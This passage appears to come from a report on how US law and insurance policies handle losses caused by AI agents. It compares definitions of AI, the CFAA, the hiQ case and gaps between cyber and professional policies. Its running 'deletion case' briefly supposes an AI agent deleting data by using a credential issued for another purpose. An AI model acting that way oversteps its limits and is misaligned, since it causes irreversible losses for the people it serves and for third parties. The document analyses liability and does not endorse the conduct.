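A common definition of generative AI would help with some claims. The factory camera that marks parts "pass" or "fail" might count as generative AI under one policy but not under another, and a broker cannot easily explain the difference to the factory's owner. If all the company's insurers used the same definition, the company could at least buy one policy that covered exactly what another excluded.

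None of the twelve disputed cells in the table depends on the definition of AI. In the deletion case, everyone would accept that the agent is an AI system, but they would disagree about whether it had authorisation, which computers the policy covers, whether data is property, and what a test should compare. *AB 316* and Berkley's exclusion define AI in nearly the same words but have opposite effects on the company, because their other provisions serve different purposes.

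### The case for separate boundaries

Giving every rule the same boundary would remove the conflicts, but each boundary would work badly outside its own field. If the CFAA punished people for any intrusion that "arose out of" their use of AI, the person who asked an agent to fix a login problem could be a criminal. If an AI exclusion applied only to harm that somebody intended, it would exclude very little, and insurers worried about thousands of related claims might stop selling the policy. If cyber policies covered everything in the engineers' control loop, they would pay for every bad decision an agent made, and customers who don't use agents could pay for those decisions through their premiums.

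Separate boundaries also let one rule stay narrow because another can cover the same conduct. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not access without authorisation under the CFAA, the US anti-hacking statute. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

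This argument is weaker for insurance. A legislature has reasons to make hacking law narrower than contract law, but nobody designed the gap between the company's cyber policy and its professional policy. Different insurers wrote them, and the company may discover the gap only when it makes a claim. Morgan Lewis advises companies to check that their insurance and their contractual promises to compensate others match who actually controls credentials, configuration and monitoring. For instance, a company that promises to pay for whatever its agent does on a provider's system should check that at least one policy covers losses caused by an agent using a valid token.

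The company can close this kind of gap without waiting for a common definition or a new law. It could ask its cyber insurer to amend the policy to count an agent's use of a credential issued for another purpose as unauthorised access. In the deletion case, with both AI exclusions in force, this change would be worth $620,000 to the company. The insurer would probably charge more for it and might insist on logs of what the agent reads.
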